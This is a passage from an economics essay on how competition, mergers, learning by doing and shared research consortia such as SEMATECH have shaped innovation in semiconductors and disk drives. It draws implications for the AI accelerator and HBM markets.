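This history doesn't establish that AMD spurred Intel, and it is a poor test of the 4.2 percent difference in the simulations. That difference shortens the time in which speed doubles by about three weeks, so a three-year delay would hide it completely. The delay also has other explanations. Transistors had become much harder to shrink, and EUV machines weren't ready when Intel designed the process. Bob Swan, Intel's chief executive in 2019, blamed an overly aggressive target for transistor density, which doesn't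 suggest complacency. Goettler and Gordon assumed that progress in manufacturing equipment contributed steadily throughout, so their model can't separate these causes from the effect of AMD's strength.

The delay is better evidence against the model's assumption that a firm whose research fails in one quarter has the same chance of success in the next if it spends the same amount. Under that assumption long runs of failure are rare, but Intel's problems with 10 nm lasted for years. If Intel had been the only seller, its customers would have had to wait, but they could buy AMD chips made in TSMC's factories. The model includes the benefit of two separate attempts each quarter but very little of the benefit of having a second supplier during a long failure, so it probably undervalues a rival. The model also leaves out foundries. AMD no longer owned factories and could change manufacturers when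 one fell behind, which Intel could not easily do.

Intel's quick response to Ryzen is the best evidence that AMD influenced Intel. But Intel already sold server processors with more than twenty cores in 2016, so AMD may have changed what Intel offered PC buyers more than what Intel was able to make. Goettler and Gordon's model can't show this difference because it gives each firm a single product, so a firm can't hold back a better one.

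### A dozen disk-drive makers become three

The number of important PC processor makers didn't change between 1993 and 2004, so Goettler and Gordon had to infer the effect of losing a rival without observing it. The hard disk drive industry provides more evidence. It once had several dozen makers. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), its leader has changed several times in four decades, while Intel has dominated processors for almost 50 years.

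Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied the years from 1996 to 2016, when a dozen makers became three: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. They inferred each firm's costs from its market share. Disk drives of the same capacity are nearly identical, so the model assumes that a firm with a larger share must have lower costs:

cost per unit = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.04)

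The 1.04 is the estimated percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If a given amount of storage sells for $100, a firm with 40 percent of the market must have a cost of about $62, and one with 20 percent a cost of about $81. The profit margins calculated this way moved broadly in line with those in Western Digital's accounts, and less closely with those in Seagate's.

Igami and Uetake then inferred the costs of research, mergers and entry from the firms' decisions. Frequent mergers that added little profit, for example, would imply that merging was cheap. With these costs they could simulate the industry under different merger rules.

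*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* found that a firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms grows from one to three, then levels off. Its authors' article for LSE Business Review puts the leveling-off point at four or five firms. A strong firm with a dozen rivals hardly cares whether one more survives, and a weak one may not bother to invest because it expects to leave anyway. In the paper's 2016 draft, the incentive kept rising slowly beyond three firms for the most productive ones but often fell for the least productive.

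The conclusion differs from Goettler and Gordon's partly because the products are different. Disk drives are also durable, but people replaced their computers to get new processors and operating systems, and the new computers came with new drives. A disk-drive monopolist would not have had to persuade owners that their old drives were too slow, so it would have been closer to Arrow's monopolist, which has little to gain from replacing its own product.

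American regulators have in practice blocked high-tech mergers that would leave fewer than three firms. Igami and Uetake's 2019 slides compare this rule with looser and stricter ones:

| Regulators block mergers when this many firms remain, or fewer | Mergers | Firms that fail | Innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all mergers allowed) | 6.1 | 6.2 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| 3 (current practice) | 4.2 | 7.7 | 48.8 |
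| 4 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 49.9 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 50.5 |

Allowing every merger reduces the number of innovations by about 7 percent. A permissive rule encourages some early investment, because firms can hope for monopoly profits or a good price from a buyer, but the later loss of competition outweighs this. Rules stricter than the current one add little innovation. About 12 firms disappear under every rule, since many firms that can't merge fail instead.

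The exact threshold for blocking mergers is uncertain. The best rule in the 2016 draft was to block mergers when five or fewer firms remained, and a 2017 draft put the number at six, according to Bennato and colleagues. The published article concludes only that blocking mergers at three or fewer is about right. The more stable finding is that the harm from going below three firms is much larger than the benefit of stricter rules.

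"Innovation" here also has the narrow meaning of an improvement in a firm's productivity, which Igami and Uetake infer from the firm's costs. For disk drives, the equivalent of Moore's law is the steady growth in how much data fits on a disk, and the 2016 draft treated this growth as given, whatever the number of firms. The plateau is therefore evidence about how hard firms try to produce more cheaply than their rivals, but much weaker evidence about how fast the technology itself advances.

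### Before and after the 2011–12 mergers

Bennato and colleagues studied the end of this consolidation without a structural model. Seagate bought Samsung's disk-drive business, Western Digital bought Hitachi's, and regulators made Western Digital sell some of Hitachi's production lines to Toshiba. The acquisitions reduced the number of makers from five to three, with about 40, 40 and 20 percent of the market.

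To estimate what would have happened without the mergers, the researchers compared the merged firms with makers of flash memory, which stores data on chips. They arranged the data as a table of firms and quarters, blanked out the merged firms' entries after the mergers, and filled in the blanks using patterns in the rest of the table. The difference between the real and filled-in entries is the estimated effect of the mergers.

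Research spending rose as a share of revenue, while the number of new patents fell. Seagate and Toshiba introduced more new models, and Western Digital introduced fewer. Bennato and colleagues suggest that patents fell because the firms no longer needed to duplicate research or block each other's inventions. Their 2019 draft, however, reported a rise in Seagate's patents, so the finding that patents fell appears to depend on the method. The rise in research spending as a share of revenue may partly reflect lower revenue rather than more research, because sales of disk drives were falling from 2011.

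The difference between Seagate and Western Digital may be due to Chinese regulators. They required both companies to keep the businesses they had acquired separate for a time, but the conditions were stricter for Western Digital and lasted two years instead of one. Western Digital had to run duplicate production and sales operations and couldn't cut research below its earlier level. It had about 81,000 employees afterwards to Seagate's 54,000, although the storage capacity they shipped differed by only 8 percent. Seagate had to spend at least $800 million a year on research, which was less than it was already spending. It could combine much more of its work with Samsung's, and its research then produced more new models per dollar.

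Igami and Uetake's plateau suggests that a fall to three firms would do little harm, and the results for Seagate and Toshiba fit this. But three firms are too few to establish a pattern, and the flash-memory makers are an imperfect comparison because their technology was younger and was replacing disk drives in laptops. The study also provides no evidence on a fall from three firms to two, where the structural model predicts more harm.

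### What carries over to AI accelerators

Accelerators are durable, like PC processors, but few are bought to replace old ones. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, about 60 percent of all the computing capacity ever installed is less than a year old. In Goettler and Gordon's model, rapid growth from new buyers weakens a monopolist's incentive to improve its products and strengthens that of competing firms. Customers have accepted higher prices to keep renting old Hopper chips, which suggests that the installed stock isn't yet putting much pressure on Nvidia. The finding that Intel would have innovated faster as a monopolist is therefore a poor guide to Nvidia today, though it could become a better one if growth slows and most sales are replacements.

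Nvidia's high margin isn't enough to show how much competition it faces. In the simulations, Intel and AMD together kept about 77 percent of their revenue after production costs, and Intel alone kept 85 percent. Nvidia's gross margin is slightly below 77 percent, even though its market share is much larger than that of a firm in an evenly matched pair.

HBM has three makers, so it fits the disk-drive studies better. If the plateau applies, a merger between two of them would weaken the incentive to innovate much more than a fourth maker would strengthen it. But HBM is a growing business, while disk drives were a mature one in which weak firms expected to leave.

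The accelerator market differs most from the PC processor market in its customers. Each PC buyer in Goettler and Gordon's model is too small to affect the market, and none can make a processor. The cloud companies that buy a large share of accelerators can have TSMC make their own designs, so they start with nearly the same production technology as Nvidia. They resemble the entrants in the 2014 model that start at the leader's level and keep the leader innovating. However, they still need software and design experience that a foundry can't supply.

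A customer with its own chip can also demand a lower price from Nvidia, which might slow improvement. In Goettler and Gordon's model, when Intel faced an identical rival instead of AMD, prices were a quarter lower and the best chip improved less often because each improvement earned less. Large buyers could both speed up Nvidia's progress, by threatening to leave if its chips fall behind, and slow it, by reducing what Nvidia earns when its chips keep up. Determining which effect is stronger would require data on the prices these companies negotiate, most of which are secret.

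## How far costs fall with experience, and who shares the learning

The models of processors and disk drives deal mainly with how rivalry changes prices and research. Rivals also divide production, which raises their costs because a chip factory becomes cheaper to run as it makes more chips, an effect economists call learning by doing. If two manufacturers each make half the chips, each gets half the experience unless they learn from one another.

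### Practice and working chips

Much of the learning consists of raising the yield. A factory makes many copies of a chip on each wafer, and a speck of dust or a slightly misaligned layer can ruin a copy. Engineers test the wafers, trace the faults to particular steps and adjust the process for the next batch. According to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), as much as 90 percent of a memory chip's early output could be faulty, and with experience the failure rate could fall below 10 percent.

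Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 60 chips. At a yield of 10 percent, six chips work, so each working chip costs $1,667. At 90 percent, 54 work and each costs $185.

The usual formula for learning is:

unit cost = A × E^(−b)

E is experience, usually measured by total output to date; A is the cost when E equals 1; and b sets how quickly costs fall. Doubling E multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.364, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by about 22.3 percent. Each doubling takes twice as much output as the one before, so costs fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

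*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields improve because engineers deliberately work on them, whereas the formula treats learning as a by-product of volume. A smaller manufacturer can therefore make up for some of its missing experience by spending more on engineering. The same study found that firms lose some knowledge when they move a new process out of the plant where engineers developed it, so even one firm doesn't get the full benefit of its experience in every factory.

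### Memory chips, 1974 to 1992

For years, people in the industry quoted a learning rate of 28 percent. An American government study had calculated it by comparing the average price of integrated circuits with total output between 1964 and 1975. But prices can fall without learning. One leading firm usually introduced each generation of memory chip and later often faced up to 20 competitors, which would have reduced its markup.

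Irwin and Klenow separated the two effects using data on 32 firms' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM, the kind of memory chip stacked to make HBM. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. They used the formula that Igami and Uetake later applied to disk drives, but with 1.8 in place of 1.04 because they assumed that memory buyers respond more to price. They also allowed for firms selling their first chips at a loss, since the experience lowers their later costs.

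In their model, a firm can learn from its rivals:

experience = own output + v × other firms' output at home + w × firms' output abroad

If v and w were zero, a firm would learn only from its own chips, and if they were 1, it would learn as much from any other firm's chips as from its own.

Irwin and Klenow estimated learning rates of 10 to 27 percent for the different chip generations, with an average of 20 percent. A firm learned over three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's. The rival's chip counted for an average of 0.28 of the firm's own if the rival was in the same country and 0.32 if it was abroad, so location made little difference. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, though many Americans then believed they did.

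A chip made by a rival adds less to a firm's experience than one of its own, but rivals together make many more chips. A firm with 10 percent of world output, for which each rival chip counts 0.3 times as much as its own, would have an experience of about 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37, and nearly three-quarters of that would come from other firms.

The weights of about 0.3 may be too high. They come from a simplified model that would overstate spillovers, and slightly understate learning, if the full model is correct. The full model gave much less precise weights. The effect of experience is also hard to separate from that of time, because both increase together. When Irwin and Klenow added a steady time trend, the average learning rate was still 18 percent, but the rate for one-megabit chips fell from 18.4 to 1.3 percent and that for four-megabit chips rose from 18.7 to 31.5 percent. The average is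 therefore more reliable than the figure for any one generation.

Experience making one generation of chips clearly helped firms make the next in only two of seven cases. Seven firms entered the market with the 64-kilobit generation while five left, so newcomers could compete without having made the previous chip. A leader lost most of its advantage from experience when the next generation arrived, after three to five years.

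### Foundry wafers, 2004 to 2019

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) estimated how much foundries learn from experience. Their data come from the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body that asks fabless firms each quarter what they paid for wafers. The 17,089 responses cover about a fifth of all wafers made for such firms, and exclude memory. The responses include the foundry's country but not its name, so Goldberg and colleagues model each country as a single producer. This is a fair approximation for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, and for China, where SMIC is by far the largest foundry.

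The model has three sources of experience:

experience = own output of this technology + α × own output of other technologies + μ × other countries' output of this technology

The evidence for learning across borders comes mainly from the prices foundries charge when they start making a technology. Taiwan and Japan produced 90 nm wafers early, and their prices started high and fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. If China had been learning only from its own output, the slow fall would mean it was learning very little. If it had also learned from earlier production in Taiwan and Japan, it started partway down the learning curve, where each additional wafer reduces costs by less. Other late entrants also started at lower prices than the leaders.

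Goldberg and colleagues estimated the model three times, adding one source of experience at a time:

| Sources of experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same technology | 4.49% | 3.61–5.37% |
| Plus own output of other technologies | 12.42% | 6.32–18.13% |
| Plus other countries' output of the same technology | 22.32% | 16.35–27.86% |

The last figure is close to the average for memory chips. (Goldberg and colleagues cite Irwin and Klenow's rates as 20 to 30 percent, which is higher than Irwin and Klenow reported.) The saving applies when total experience doubles, so a foundry that doubles only its own output saves less. If it has made 10 percent of the world's wafers of that type, doubling its output cuts its unit cost by about 13 percent.

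The estimated weights are 0.18 for a country's other technologies (α) and 0.14 for foreign output (μ). A supplier therefore learns about seven times as much from its own wafer as from a foreign one, compared with about three times for memory. But foreign wafers often outnumber a supplier's own by more than seven to one, so they may still contribute more experience in total.

A low entry price doesn't necessarily mean low costs, though. The model allows for differences in wages, wafer complexity and permanent subsidies, but it can't rule out subsidies paid only while production is starting. For these to explain the low entry prices, several countries would have to have paid them.

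New foundries may also have to offer discounts. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2012), in *Price and Quality Dispersion in an Offshoring Market*, found that Chinese foundries charged 17 percent less than leading Taiwanese ones for identical wafers, and that such gaps narrowed over a product's life. They showed that this pattern fits a market in which changing supplier is costly, so a newcomer has to compensate customers for moving. An article on VoxEU attributed 60 percent of the gap two and a half years after China's entry to these switching costs. The model by Goldberg and colleagues leaves them out, so its estimate of learning could include introductory discounts, in which case the true value of μ would be lower than 0.14.

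The estimates have also changed a great deal between versions. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), which summarizes the first version, gave learning rates of 3.4 percent for a single technology and 4.7 percent with learning across technologies, using data through 2015. October 2025 slides for a talk on the same project, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025), gave 44 percent with all three sources of experience, and a μ of only 0.05. The 2026 result hardly changes with different assumptions about how foundries compete, but the changes between versions suggest that it is sensitive to other choices.

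Wafer prices may also not reflect some of the improvement in yield. Foundries and their customers share the risk of faulty chips. One TSMC contract, for example, guaranteed a yield of at least 65 percent on the first 300 wafers. If the yield rises further and the wafer price stays the same, the customer pays less for each working chip, but this saving does not appear in wafer price data. The cost of a working chip may therefore fall faster than the cost of a wafer.

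### What splitting production costs

These estimates make it possible to calculate roughly what fragmentation costs in lost experience. Suppose the world has made 100 units of a technology, and compare one producer that made all of them with two that made 50 each. If the two learn nothing from each other, the unit cost of each, relative to the single producer's, is:

(50 ÷ 100)^(−0.364) = 1.29

With a spillover weight of 0.14, each has the equivalent of 50 + 0.14 × 50 = 57 units of experience:

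(57 ÷ 100)^(−0.364) = 1.23

Four equal producers have 25 units each, or 25 + 0.14 × 75 = 35.5 with spillovers.

| Equal producers | Extra unit cost without spillovers | Extra unit cost with spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 23% |
| 4 | 66% | 46% |

The calculation holds total output fixed, assumes that producers are equally capable, and leaves out learning across technologies. It includes the cost of making each additional wafer but not the cost of building duplicate factories.

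The column with spillovers roughly represents competing foundries that share suppliers and customers, and the column without spillovers roughly represents separate national supply chains. An increase in accelerator designs doesn't necessarily fit either case. Nvidia's and Google's chips both add to TSMC's experience, so the growing number of designers has done little to split learning in fabrication.

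A national split is also unlikely to be equal. If one bloc makes 90 percent of the wafers and the other 10 percent, and neither learns from the other, the larger bloc's unit cost is only about 4 percent above a single producer's, while the smaller bloc's is about 2.3 times the single producer's. Spillovers of 0.14 reduce that multiple to about 1.7. The smaller bloc therefore bears nearly all of the penalty and gains most from any knowledge that crosses the border.

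These percentages are uncertain. Varying the learning rate alone across its confidence interval gives a penalty of 16 to 30 percent for two producers with spillovers. Under the October 2025 estimates, that penalty would be about 71 percent. Under the memory estimates (a 20 percent learning rate and a spillover weight of about 0.3), the penalty is 15 percent for two producers and 27 percent for four.

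The same loss is equivalent to a delay. If cumulative output doubles every year, each of two isolated producers reaches any given cost a year later than a single producer would, and each of four reaches it two years later. With spillovers of 0.14, the delays are about ten months and a year and a half. These delays depend on how output is divided and how much knowledge spills over, but not on the learning rate, which has changed so much between versions.

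### Higher costs but smaller markups

Buyers pay the producer's cost plus a markup, and competition reduces the markup. A second producer can therefore lower prices even if it raises costs, provided the lone producer was charging enough above its cost. The estimates for memory and foundries point in opposite directions:

| Equal producers | Memory: unit cost | Memory: markup | Memory: price | Foundry: unit cost | Foundry: markup | Foundry: price |
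|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 125% | 225 | 100 | 17% | 117 |
| 2 | 115 | 38% | 159 | 123 | 11% | 137 |
| 4 | 127 | 16% | 148 | 146 | 9% | 159 |

The table applies each study's markup formula to the costs with spillovers, again holding total output fixed. A second memory maker reduces the price by about 29 percent, while a second foundry raises it by about 17 percent. If memory buyers responded to the lower price by buying more, experience would grow faster and the benefit would be larger.

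The difference comes mostly from how easily customers can do without the product. In Goldberg and colleagues' estimates, the only foundry making a technology would lose about 7 percent of its sales if it raised its price by 1 percent, partly because buyers could switch to another process node. It therefore can't charge much above its cost, and a competitor would have little markup to remove. The designer of a leading accelerator can't easily go back to an older node, so TSMC's markup on its newest wafers could be much larger. The October 2025 slides used demand that was less sensitive to price, which implies a markup of 59 percent for a lone foundry. Even with that demand, the costs in the table would make prices about 5 percent higher with two foundries than with one.

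A lone producer also has more reason to keep early prices low, because it benefits from all the experience it gains. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, recalled that when he worked in integrated circuits in the late 1960s, his company cut prices every quarter even when the market didn't demand it, and kept gaining market share. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that typical wafer prices would be about 9 percent higher in Taiwan and about 2 percent higher in Japan if local foundries ignored the future benefits of learning. The table leaves out these early discounts. They would probably shrink if production were split, because each foundry would make fewer of the later wafers and rivals would share some of the learning.

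A 23 percent rise in wafer prices would have a small effect on the final price of accelerators. Production costs are about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue, so even if wafers accounted for all of those costs, the increase would equal only about 6 percent of the accelerator's price. Competition from a rival could easily lower the price by more than that if it forced Nvidia to accept a noticeably smaller margin.

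### How knowledge reaches other foundries

The spillover weight measures how costs and prices move together across countries, but it doesn't identify how knowledge spreads. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that much of it spreads through the foundries' customers and suppliers. A fabless firm works closely with a foundry to decide how its chip will be made. If it later orders from a foundry in another country, it can pass on what it learned from the first. Standard designs and processes make this easier, and foundries encourage standardisation because it lets them pool orders from many customers.

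Equipment makers can spread knowledge in the same way. Goldberg and colleagues describe how TSMC helps ASML improve its machines for the next process node, after which ASML can apply what it learned to its work with other foundries, such as SMIC. Between 2014 and 2017, TSMC told investors that it was working closely with ASML on EUV. It reported good progress on light source power, but said that the masks, which carry the circuit pattern, were still a challenge. Intel, Samsung and TSMC together held about a quarter of ASML in the 2010s and contributed to its research. When Intel agreed to help pay for the research, ASML said the results would be available to every chipmaker without restrictions.

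Knowledge can also cross borders through licences, joint ventures and the hiring of experienced engineers. *The Battle over Knowledge* (Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik, 2026) distinguishes codified knowledge, such as written instructions, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, and from organisational knowledge. These spread by different routes, so blocking one need not block the others. For example, a foundry that cannot buy a machine may still be able to hire someone who has run one.

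Firms often share knowledge deliberately, and they can also withhold it. Three South Korean conglomerates formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985. Japanese firms expected the conglomerates to become competitors and so shared much less with them. Taiwan's government built its first pilot plant with the American company RCA. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

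The spillover weight of 0.14 can therefore change, and it may be too high for AI chips today. The data end in 2019, before TSMC began volume production on the 5 nm and 3 nm processes that Nvidia uses for the Rubin generation. American export controls have since restricted what equipment makers can sell to Chinese foundries. Even outside China, accelerator designers send nearly all their orders to TSMC, so they have little opportunity to take what they learn there to another foundry. They have more choice of packaging suppliers, but neither study measured learning in packaging.

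## The history of shared chip research

American chipmakers have funded shared research since the early 1980s, in addition to learning from one another informally. This worked best when many manufacturers made chips in much the same way. It weakened as manufacturing concentrated in fewer firms, which reduced the number of sponsors, and as chip designs became more varied, so that the remaining sponsors had less in common.

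### Cooperation against Japan

*Scaling Moore’s Wall* (Khan, 2017) uses archives and interviews to trace how this system grew and declined. It began as a response to Japan, whose trade ministry ran a $288 million programme of joint chip research from 1976 to 1980. The companies in the programme distrusted one another, and Japan's makers of manufacturing equipment benefited most. By the mid-1980s, Japanese firms had over 80 percent of the DRAM market.

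In 1982, the American chip industry's trade association set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which collects fees from companies and spends them on university research. Its members wanted help with manufacturing, but few American academics worked on the subject. SRC named its programme "Manufacturing Sciences" partly to make it more appealing to academics.

SEMATECH followed in 1987. Fourteen American chipmakers paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid the rest. More than half of the 400 technical staff at its plant in Austin, Texas, were on loan from members, and executives later told government auditors that technology spread most easily through this personal contact. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*).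 A company with $3 billion in sales therefore paid half a percent, while one with $50 million would have paid 2 percent. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford to join.

SEMATECH's smaller members wanted help developing manufacturing processes, while the larger ones wanted better equipment. Equipment was easier to agree on, because members could all buy an improved machine without revealing how they used it. SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left over the next two years, complaining that SEMATECH had strayed from its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips.

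At first, an equipment maker that accepted SEMATECH's help couldn't sell the resulting machine to non-members for a year. SEMATECH dropped this rule in 1991 after equipment makers and non-members objected, although members could still get new machines six to nine months early. As a result, companies that hadn't paid for the research soon benefited from much of it.

American chipmakers had overtaken their Japanese rivals in world sales by 1993. Better equipment had helped cut the Japanese advantage in yield from 50 percent in 1985 to 9 percent in 1991. SEMATECH probably contributed to the recovery, but American firms had also moved from DRAM to more profitable chips, the dollar had fallen, and a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition.

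### One kind of transistor

Rivals could share so much research because nearly all of them were improving the same kind of circuit. By the 1990s, most chips used CMOS, a type of circuit that pairs two kinds of transistor to save power. For about three decades, engineers improved these circuits mainly by shrinking them. This worked for memory chips and processors alike, so a more precise lithography machine helped every manufacturer. Makers of memory and PC processors were usually the first to invest in new manufacturing technology, and foundries soon offered it to fabless firms.

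This regular progress also let the industry plan. The trade association took over the industry's roadmap in 1992, and Gordon Moore was the first chairman of the committee in charge. The roadmap looked 15 years ahead, so an equipment maker could start work on a machine long before anyone was ready to order it. SRC rearranged its research to match the chapters of the 1994 edition. Trade associations from Japan, South Korea and Europe became joint sponsors of the roadmap in 1998, and by 1999 both SRC and SEMATECH had foreign members.

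The roadmap coordinated research, but competition had more effect on the pace of progress. Makers of PC processors raced to sell the fastest chip, and the critical dimension of their transistors shrank faster than any edition had projected. The roadmap was also a poor guide once past trends ended. The 2003 edition forecast that processor speeds would rise from about 3 gigahertz to 53 gigahertz by 2018. Heat stopped the increase within a few years, and manufacturers began putting several processor cores on each chip instead.

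Academics who followed the roadmap also tended to work on the industry's most immediate problems. A 1995 study for SRC and the trade association found that industry and government were spending too little on long-term research. SRC responded by setting up university centres intended for more adventurous research, but their work stayed within CMOS for most of the following decade.

### How copper wiring spread

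Even research that a company tried to keep secret could spread quickly, as happened with copper wiring. Metal wires connect the transistors on a chip, and for about thirty years manufacturers made them from aluminium. Copper has about 40 percent less electrical resistance, which allows faster chips that give off less heat. But the gases that etch aluminium into wires don't work well on copper, and copper atoms drift into silicon and damage the transistors.

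IBM began research on copper in the 1960s and eventually reversed the usual process of covering a wafer with metal and etching away the surplus. Its engineers cut trenches in an insulating layer, lined them with a barrier to contain the copper, filled them by electroplating and polished the surface flat. IBM found around 1989 that electroplating worked, although many people in the industry thought it ludicrous to dip a clean wafer in a plating bath. The company kept the discovery secret. When it began developing a plating machine with the equipment maker Novellus in 1995, it put the project in Portland, Oregon, close to Intel's development facilities, to mislead competitors.

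IBM announced its copper interconnect technology in September 1997 and shipped its first copper chips a year later. Motorola followed within a year of that. *The many faces of absorptive capacity* (Lim, 2009) investigated how companies that had done much less research caught up so quickly.

| Company | Start of copper research | Papers on copper wiring, 1985–1997 | First copper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
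| IBM | 1960s | 40 | September 1998 |
| Motorola | 1990 | 3 | Mid-1999 |
| TSMC | Mid-1998 | 0 | Late 1999 |
| UMC | Mid-1998 | 0 | Late 1999 |
| AMD | 1995 | 1 | June 2000 |
| Hitachi | About 1986 | 5 | Late 2000 (forecast) |
| Intel | 1988 | 3 | 2002 (forecast) |

Before 1997, much of the knowledge about copper spread through SEMATECH, which made copper a priority around 1988 and paid for research at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Cornell and the State University of New York. Researchers there acknowledged that they were rediscovering what IBM already knew, but they published their findings, and chipmakers could recruit people who had worked on the research. People also carried some knowledge between organizations. One man who co-wrote an influential Intel paper on copper in 1989 had come from IBM, and he later became a co-inventor on patents from SEMATECH's project at Cornell.

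After IBM's announcement, latecomers learned mainly from equipment makers and from companies that already had the technology. Lim uses the term "encoded knowledge" for what a buyer can get ready-made in a machine or process, as distinct from knowledge of a scientific discipline or of a particular technology. The availability of encoded knowledge helps explain how TSMC and UMC could ship copper chips about 18 months after they started work, although neither had published anything on the subject.

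Patents suggest that IBM was the main source. Other organisations' copper patents cited IBM's 162 times, more than twice as often as they cited any other company's. Patent examiners add some citations, so these don't prove that the inventors had learned from IBM. But every commercial process at the time used IBM's method, which was so counterintuitive that rivals probably didn't all arrive at it independently.

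IBM's research may have paid off even though the company's lead was short. Its share price rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $5 billion to its market value. But few companies were still willing to spend three decades on a problem. According to Khan, Texas Instruments closed its central laboratory in the 1990s and IBM tied its research more closely to its products. Intel and Motorola had never set up central laboratories.

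### Less duplication or less effort?

Joining SEMATECH could have led members to spend either more or less on research. If they joined to fund work that each would otherwise have left to the others, their total spending should have risen. If they joined to avoid repeating the same work, it should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow describe what a member gains from sharing with a simple equation:

effective research = own research + θ × SEMATECH's budget

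The parameter θ is the number of dollars of its own research that each member replaces for every dollar spent at SEMATECH. All 14 members could use the same result, so if θ were 1, a dollar spent at SEMATECH would replace a total of $14 of research in their own laboratories.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including 6 of SEMATECH's 14 members. They compared the share of sales that members and non-members spent on research, allowing for each firm's age, its usual research spending, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced members' research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales. A typical reduction of 1.4 percent of sales came to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

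Members' research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, but non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. The $300 million is therefore an estimate of how much more members would have spent without SEMATECH.

This estimate includes the fees that members paid to SEMATECH. The six members in the data owed at most $90 million a year in required fees, so they would have cut their own research by up to $390 million, nearly twice SEMATECH's budget. Sharing results among 14 firms could easily explain a cut of that size, but so could the firms putting less effort into research.

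If members were only avoiding duplicate research, they should have kept improving as fast as before. Irwin and Klenow's estimates of SEMATECH's effect on members' yearly productivity growth are too imprecise to test this. They ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 5.8, with standard errors of roughly 4 to 5 points. Members' profits rose compared with those of non-members, but cutting useful research would also raise profits for a while.

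The spending estimate is less solid than it first appeared. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the same data and found almost no reduction where Irwin and Klenow had reported one of about 1 percent of sales. When they gave large firms more weight, they still found a reduction of 1.5 percent. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. They removed firms that didn't belong, added others and extended the data to 1998. With large firms weighted more heavily, most of the new estimates still showed lower spending by members, but the size of the effect varied widely and many of the estimates were very imprecise.

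Flamm and Wang argued that even a reliable estimate of spending wouldn't show why members joined, because sharing research can raise spending as well as lower it. Suppose two firms each need to spend 60 on preliminary research and then 50 on a product that will earn 100. Neither goes ahead alone, because the total cost of 110 exceeds the 100 it would earn. If they split the preliminary work, each pays 30 + 50 = 80, and both go ahead. Their combined spending rises from nothing to 160. Joint funding of research that benefits everyone can also lower spending, if little of the knowledge would have leaked to rivals without it.

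Less duplication is still the likelier explanation for any fall in members' research spending. When Irwin and Klenow asked members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets, five replied. Two said it had made their research more efficient and so let them spend less, and three reported no effect. When the federal subsidy ended in 1996, members kept SEMATECH going and paid more than before. That alone doesn't prove they were working as hard as they had been, since rivals can also profit by agreeing to slow down together. But competition pushed chip technology ahead of the roadmap during the 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with a general drop in effort.

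Some of the benefit seems to have gone to companies that bought chips. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares rose strongly for members that made computers or other systems as well as chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly changed for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and AMD. Shares in some non-members also rose. Competition may have forced chipmakers to pass much of the benefit on to their customers.

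Irwin and Klenow concluded that avoiding duplicate research didn't justify a subsidy, because firms already have good reason to save money. Flamm and Wang disagreed, because inventors usually can't charge every customer an invention's full value, even when rivals can't copy it. Firms may therefore do too little research whether or not they share it.

### Fewer sponsors with less in common

The number of companies with leading-edge factories fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015, and by 2017 SEMATECH no longer existed as a separate organisation. Khan argues that consolidation left too few firms interested in paying for pre-competitive research. If sponsors split the cost of a $200 million programme equally, each pays about $7 million when there are 29 of them and $25 million when there are 8.

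A project with fewer sponsors is also more vulnerable when one leaves. The Global 450 Consortium tried to replace wafers 300 millimetres across with 450-millimetre ones, which have 2.25 times the area. Equipment makers needed enough customers to justify redesigning their machines. The project stalled after Intel and Samsung withdrew. The industry had managed a similar change in the late 1990s, when American and Japanese companies agreed on standards for 300-millimetre wafers.

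Companies increasingly wanted different things from research. As shrinking transistors brought smaller gains, some turned to chips designed for particular tasks, such as Google's chips for its own machine learning. Improvements to such a chip mainly help the company whose software it runs, unlike better transistors, which help nearly every chipmaker. Other customers stayed with older technology. In late 2016, processes that TSMC had introduced around the turn of the century still accounted for 10 percent of its sales.

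Sponsors also began to specify what their money was for. SRC let members earmark funds for projects they chose. Khan sees the same client-contractor relationship at imec, a Belgian research centre. Clients may still benefit from what a centre's staff learned on earlier projects, but they have less reason to fund work that any rival could use.

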